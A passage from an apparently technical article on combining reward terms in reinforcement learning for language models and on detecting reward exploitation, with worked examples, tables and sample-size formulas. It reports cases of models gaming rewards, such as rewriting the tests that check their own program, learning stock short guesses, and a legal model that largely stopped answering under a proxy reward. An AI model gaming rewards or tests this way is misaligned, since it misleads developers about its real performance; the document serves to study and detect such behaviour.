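Adding conditions also makes rewards rarer. Suppose a policy solves 5% of problems, uses the right tags 80% of the time and stays within the length limit half the time, and that these are independent. Only 2% of its rollouts meet all three conditions. The share of groups of 16 rollouts with any reward falls from 56% when only correctness is required to 28% when all three conditions are. A right answer with a missing tag gets the same reward as nonsense, so the policy can't learn which condition it failed.

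Truncation, which Liu and colleagues used in *DLER*, rewards a solution only if it is both correct and within the length limit. Under the break-even rule, it is a gate with an infinite weight, so it favors even a poor guess over a solution that runs past the limit. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, in which truncation at 4,000 tokens lowered the score by 8.5 points on AIME 2024, where many solutions need more room, but by less than one point on MATH-500.

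### Weights that change during training

A schedule lets one term dominate early and another later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, train small models to recover from failed tool calls with

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[w_{\text{fmt}}(t)\,R_{\text{fmt}} + w_{\text{corr}}(t)\,R_{\text{corr}} + R_{\text{len}}\right]$$

During training, the maximum format reward inside the brackets falls from 3 to 2, while the maximum correctness reward rises from 2 to 3. The policy first learns to write calls that software can read, then to choose the right function and arguments. The length term reaches its maximum of 1 at a target length.

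The final weights still matter because the policy keeps the habits they reward. At the end of this schedule, a well-formed call of the target length receives a reward of 1.0 if it is entirely wrong and 2.0 if it is perfect.

GRPO also weakens the effect of gradually reducing the format weight. It divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the weight cancels when rollouts in a group differ only in format. Reducing it from 3 to 2 changes nothing in such groups, and the format term keeps its full influence there until its weight reaches zero. Without the division, its influence would shrink with its weight.

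Another weakness is that a schedule based on step counts moves to the next stage whether or not the policy has learned the first skill. A developer can tie the switch to a measured result, such as format compliance on held-out problems. Length terms come second rather than first, as in *Kimi k1.5*, which added the length reward only after an initial phase of training.

### Rescaling each term separately

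Decoupled normalization changes the advantages and leaves the rewards alone. In GDPO, Liu and colleagues first rescale each reward within its group and then add the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

A second step rescales the sums across the whole batch, which keeps updates from growing as the developer adds terms. When Liu and colleagues left out this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

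The main benefit of GDPO is that weights no longer cancel. If a group has four right answers and only one exceeds the token limit, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 whatever the weight on length. GDPO gives it −1.73 at a weight of 1 and −0.43 at a weight of 0.25, before the batch step scales all advantages by a common factor.

Rescaling each term separately also prevents a sudden reversal when terms conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which combines GDPO with a weight that grows during training, notes that opposing terms can shrink the standard deviation of their sum and so amplify noise. Suppose half the answers in a group are long and correct, and the other half are short and wrong. With a length weight of 0.99, the correct answers total 1 and the wrong ones 0.99, and GRPO gives the correct answers an advantage of 1. With a weight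 of 1.01, GRPO gives them an advantage of −1. Under GDPO, their advantage before the batch step changes only from 0.01 to −0.01.

Liu and colleagues found modest but fairly consistent gains from GDPO. Averaged over five tool-calling runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3% under GRPO. With the plain length reward, GDPO also beat GRPO on AIME for all three models they trained. But better rescaling does not remove the reward for short wrong answers, and all three models still scored lower on AIME than before training, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct falling from 63.7% to 56.9%.

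The method also exaggerates rare failures. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are right and one of those 8 lacks a tag. Its rescaled format score is −3.87, while its correctness score is +1. At equal weights, this rollout's advantage is −2.87, compared with −0.74 for a wrong answer with all its tags. GRPO would have given both −0.88. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* relies on a small constant in the denominator to handle terms that hardly vary. This works when every rollout has the same score, but not when one of 16 differs. For the right answer without the tag to have the higher advantage, the format weight would have to be below about 0.48 times the correctness weight.

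Verma tried a method similar to the GDPO of Liu and colleagues, but developed independently, on the search agent. The method rescaled F1, grounding and each of the three penalties separately, and none of its four versions matched the gated sum. Verma attributes this to correlation between the terms, since a policy that searches well tends to produce better grounded answers but also uses more searches. Rescaling the terms separately pushed the policy in conflicting directions, and correctness lost its dominant influence.

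These runs are weak evidence against the method because one version crashed, another ran out of memory after about 213 steps, and Verma gives no measured score for the first two. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trained a search agent with Liu and colleagues' GDPO, so the method can be used for search tasks.

Correctness can still lose much of its influence, but a developer can estimate the loss in advance. If five rescaled terms are uncorrelated and have equal weights, the correlation between correctness and the total advantage is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. Raising the correlation to 0.9 while correctness keeps a weight of 1 requires reducing the weight of each of the other four terms to about 0.24 or less.

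## Detecting exploitation during and after a training run

Gates and careful weights make exploitation less likely but don't rule it out, so a developer also has to check each run. The total reward is no help, because a policy that exploits a term raises the total. These checks work best in this order:

1. Log every reward term separately for each rollout.
2. Measure accuracy on held-out problems with a checker that training does not use.
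3. Average each auxiliary term separately over correct and incorrect rollouts.
4. Look for terms that have reached their maximum.
5. Plot the longest responses as well as the average length.
6. Measure repetition within responses and variety between them.
7. Read samples.
8. Train a control on correctness alone, with equal compute.

### What to log

*What Broke & Why* recommends saving the full text of each evaluation rollout, along with the value of every reward term, the extracted answer, a truncation flag, and the version numbers of the reward code and parser. A developer who later finds a fault in one reward term can rescore old rollouts without generating new ones. Liu and colleagues could see GRPO's late decline in correctness because they plotted correctness and length separately.

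Average values don't show which term is driving the updates, since GRPO responds to differences within a group. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, built an alarm on those differences. They trained chat models with a preference model that scores several aspects of quality, and tracked each aspect's share of the variance:

$$\alpha_k(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(R_k)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}_t(R_j)}, \qquad D(t) = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\,\log\frac{\alpha_k(t)}{\alpha_k(0)}$$

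$D$ is zero while the shares match those at the start, and it grows as one aspect comes to dominate. Computing it doesn't require correct answers. When $D$ passed a threshold, the software lowered the weight on the dominant aspect and raised the KL penalty. By the third epoch, with the larger of the two preference models tested, this added 3.7 points to the chat model's win rate on a benchmark. With a very low threshold, though, the results were worse than without these adjustments.

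The shares also change during healthy training, because a length term with a fixed weight gains influence as the policy gets more accurate. A rising share for length is therefore a reason to investigate, but not evidence of gaming.

### A checker that training does not use

A second checker can expose a flaw in the training checker that new problems alone can't, because the training checker will accept the same exploit on them. *Right in the Right Way* used a number puzzle in which the model writes a program and can also rewrite the file that tests it. The training reward ran the program against the model's own version of the tests. A second reward, not used in training, measured whether the model had solved the puzzle, and the gap between the two rewards measured the cheating. For mathematics, the second checker can be an answer extractor with different rules, since strict and lenient extractors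 make opposite mistakes.

The form of the test problems also matters. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) points out that a policy can guess when there are few possible answers, as in multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. In its experiments, training accuracy rose steeply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on free-form versions of the same questions.

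If the reward rises while held-out accuracy falls, as happened with Verma's search agent, the developer should stop and inspect the reward. A flat reward is harder to interpret. *What Broke & Why* suggests checking in how many groups every rollout gets the same reward. If this is true of most groups, the policy has little to learn from. If rewards vary within most groups, the run may only need more time, because in Verma's experiments the reward lagged behind changes in the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps.

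### Correct and incorrect rollouts

An auxiliary reward term that gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones works against correctness from the first update. The comparison has to be between rollouts for the same problem. Easy problems produce answers that are both short and right, so a brevity term can look better than it is when scores are compared across the whole training set.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) tested 50 reward functions written by a language model. It added each one to three fixed rewards for format and correctness, and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps. One harmful function deducted a point if the known answer appeared in the reasoning and added a point otherwise. The model trained with it solved 5.5% of the test problems. Reasoning that reaches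 the right answer normally contains it, so comparing this function's values on correct and incorrect rollouts would have exposed the fault before training.

The highest-ranked function also looked easy to exploit. It paid 3 points for at least three non-empty lines of reasoning, whatever they contained, so three lines of filler would have earned the maximum. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore audited the trained model on all 1,319 test problems:

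| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines of reasoning | 6.47 | 5.51 |
| Lines with an arithmetic step | 63% | 51% |

Responses averaged 6.13 lines overall, but a policy that wrote lines only for the bonus would have gained nothing by writing more than three. The lines also contained more arithmetic in correct responses than in incorrect ones, which would not be true of filler. The audit found no sign of simple padding, though it can't rule out subtler exploits.

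The benefit of the bonus is also uncertain, because the audit doesn't report how many lines the model wrote without it. If the model already wrote six, the bonus was at its maximum from the start and could hardly have taught it anything. Accuracy was 64.9% with the bonus and 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone, but both figures come from a strict extractor. For another reward combination in the audit, a looser extractor raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%. The audit doesn't give a looser-extractor score for the fixed rewards alone, so some of the 21-point gain may come from formatting.

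### Saturation, long responses and repetition

Once a reward term reaches its maximum, its curve stays flat even if the responses change in other ways, as in the mathematics runs by Liu and colleagues. Average length can also hide a few very long responses. If 99% of responses have 2,000 tokens and 1% have 32,000, the average is only 2,300, so the developer should also plot the 99th percentile, the maximum and the share of responses that hit the token limit.

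Long responses are often repetitive. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a correctness reward, using learned models that score each reasoning step. With two of these models, the reward rose quickly while test accuracy fell. Responses became very long, and a score for repeated word sequences came close to its maximum of 1.

Repetition scores depend on length, because a longer text naturally repeats more phrases. A length penalty can therefore improve the score without making the writing less repetitive. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a project that taught models to reason in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) reject any measure of behavior that correlates with output length. A developer can instead score repetition in a fixed window, such as the last 500 tokens of each trace.

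Variety between responses is most informative on problems that the policy usually gets wrong. Responses to an easy problem normally agree because most of them reach the right answer. If responses to a hard problem converge on the same short wrong answer, the policy has probably learned a stock guess.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained a model on a reward that ignored correctness and recorded what several alarms would have shown. The model was Qwen3-8B, and the task was to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was

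$$R = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{j} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

where $\tilde{c}$, $\tilde{j}$ and $\tilde{w}$ stand for the number of citations, legal jargon terms and words. Each is the distance from the untrained model's average in standard deviations, with a cap at 3. The researchers also logged a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, which played no part in training.

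Over about 15,000 scored responses, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. They then tested the model on 320 other questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average words | 107 | 193 |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

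The trained model answered only about 35 questions, too few to tell whether its accuracy on them had really improved.

Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal policy under this reward, because leaving out the answer loses no reward. However, the token limit may have cut off the model's answers, in which case the model may not have learned to abstain. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and averaged about 250 in the second half of training. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the length term kept increasing beyond the limit. The length term caused the failure under either explanation. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle which one is right, but the researchers have not done so.

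Their main alarm was the rolling correlation between the proxy and true rewards over a window of 128 pairs. They expected it to be near 1 for a healthy reward and near zero or below for an exploited one. The correlation hovered near zero and ended at −0.02. With 128 pairs, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.17 in either direction, so the frequent dips below zero mean little.

The alarm correctly flagged the reward, but it could not show when the model stopped answering, because the reward had never depended on correctness. A developer could compute the same correlation on the untrained model's rollouts and reject such a reward before training. If the reward includes a correctness term, the developer should correlate only the auxiliary terms with correctness, since the total reward will correlate with it automatically.

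The true reward didn't reveal the collapse either. On the test questions, it averaged 0.10 before training (50% right minus 40% wrong) and about 0.03 afterwards. The drop was small because guessing on yes-or-no questions and not answering both average close to zero. The share of questions answered was a much clearer signal, falling by 79 percentage points.

Another alarm put the proxy and true rewards on a common scale and subtracted the gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward. The difference rose from zero to 1.1 by the end of the run. To set the scale, the researchers assumed that the two rewards moved together during the first tenth of training. But accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, within that first tenth. The KL divergence from the original model was only 0.007 at that point, so a developer relying on it would probably have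 missed the drop.

A third measure, meant to show how lawyerly a response looked, rose to 0.98 out of 1 and stopped being informative because it depended mostly on length, which the reward was already pushing to its limit. A diagnostic therefore has to measure something the reward does not.

This was one run with one seed, and few developers would leave correctness out of the reward altogether. But even with an ordinary mixed reward, correctness doesn't affect how answers in a group compare when all of them are wrong.

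### Reading samples

A random sample shows typical responses, but the developer should also read the longest responses and the wrong answers with the highest rewards. Automatic checks can miss what a knowledgeable reader would notice. In one set of outputs from the legal model, all 12 case names passed a format check, but *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times and *Bowers v. Hardy* resembled the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

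The hint tests showed that exploits don't always appear in a model's traces. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its reward, without changing its weights. In three tasks with exploitable rewards, the resulting instructions often described the exploit explicitly. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their traces, even when they exploited the reward often.

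Optimizing a prompt first is a useful way to test a new reward for exploits, because reinforcement learning took 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. The tasks favored this method because the exploits needed no written reasoning, and most of the runs told the program to look for exploits. Prompt optimization could also miss an exploit that a model can learn through training but can't carry out from instructions.

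### A control trained on correctness alone

A comparison with the untrained model can't separate the effect of an auxiliary term from the effect of training. That requires a control trained without the term, using the same starting model, prompts, settings and rule for choosing a checkpoint. For example, *MLToolBench* (2026), which studies agents that build machine learning systems, trained its method and an outcome-only control on the same tasks for 100 updates, with three seeds each, and tested only the final checkpoints. The control succeeded on 46.8% to 48.8% of familiar types of task, and every run of the new method did better.

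When a reward shortens responses, each training step uses less compute. If the penalized policy generates half as many tokens per step as the control, 1,000 of its steps use about as much generation compute as 500 steps of the control. Comparing the two at equal steps shows whether the penalty harms learning, while comparing them at equal compute shows whether the extra steps make up for the harm.

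A random reward is a useful second control. In the Greek experiments by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, reinforcement learning cut the share of responses without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%. The share stayed flat under a random reward, so further training alone does not explain the improvement.

### Three explanations for the same drop

Suppose a developer adds a length penalty that halves the number of tokens, and measured accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. The developer had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to five points on either the easy or the hard half of the test. The invented figures below show three runs with the same headline result, assuming that the differences are too large to be chance:

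| Measurement | Control | Gaming | Accepted trade-off | Measurement fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy, training checker | 80% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy, separate checker | 80% | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| Easy half, separate checker | 96% | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Hard half, separate checker | 64% | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Tokens per wrong answer, hard half | 7,000 | 300 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
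| Responses in which the training checker finds no answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

In the gaming run, accuracy drops only on hard problems, where wrong answers have shrunk to 300 tokens. The policy now guesses on some of these problems instead of trying to solve them, so the length reward needs a gate or a lower weight.

In the trade-off run, the policy still works through the hard problems, and the losses of three and five points are within the limit, so the developer can keep the model. Without a limit set in advance, the developer might be tempted to call the gaming run a trade-off too, because its average loss is the same.

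In the last run, the model solves as many problems as before, but the training checker can't find 5% of its answers. The developer should fix the checker and rescore the saved responses. The model's reasoning has not become less accurate, though the missing layout is still a fault if other software needs it.

### How many runs and test problems a two-point drop needs

Two runs with the same reward can differ by two points because of the random seed, which affects the order of the training data and the sampling of rollouts. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, the number of runs needed for each reward is about

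$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a two-point drop:

| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per reward |
|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 4 |
| 1.7 points | 12 |
| 4.4 points | 76 |
| 5.0 points | 98 |

The formula is slightly too optimistic for small numbers, so a standard deviation of 1.0 really calls for about six runs.

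Published values cover this whole range. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), programming models with 32 billion parameters varied by 0.5 points or less, and those with 7 billion varied by about 0.7 to 1.0 points. *PRIOR* (2026) found a variation of 0.2 points for one starting model and 1.1 for another under the same correctness reward. Ahmadi and colleagues' best reward combination varied by 1.7 points, and *What Broke & Why* reports a variation of about 5 points.

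Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but in supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In their lowest-scoring run, 41% of responses lacked the requested answer line, so faulty formatting may explain some of the variation. Most of these estimates come from only three seeds, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

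Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the variation between seeds. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports an average over 14 benchmarks that varied by about 0.3 points between seeds. In three runs of each, its method scored 3.2 points higher than the baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7.

The test also needs enough problems. If both models answer the same $N$ problems and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$, the number needed is about

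$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

For a two-point drop, $\Delta$ is 0.02. The test then needs about 1,950 problems if the models differ on 10% of them, and about 3,900 if they differ on 20%. On MATH-500, with 10% disagreement, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a two-point drop could easily be chance. On one year's AIME, two points is less than one problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points just from retesting the same models with different random seeds.

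Sampling several responses per problem reduces that noise, but neither extra samples nor extra training runs can replace a larger set of problems. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which studied small game-playing agents, found that with 64 test maps, no number of seeds could bring the error for one type of agent within five points. More test problems also reduce the variation between seeds. In *SD-Search* (2026), which studied search agents, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with over 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on one with 125.

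Variation between training runs and the limited number of test problems both add error to a comparison of two rewards. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points and the two rewards' models disagree on 10% of problems, 12 runs per reward and 2,000 problems would detect a real two-point drop only about half the time. Doubling both the runs and the problems raises the chance to about 80%. Few developers can afford 24 runs per reward. With one or two, they should treat a two-point drop as inconclusive and look first at measures that exploitation can change much more, such as the share of questions answered or the length of wrong answers on hard problems.
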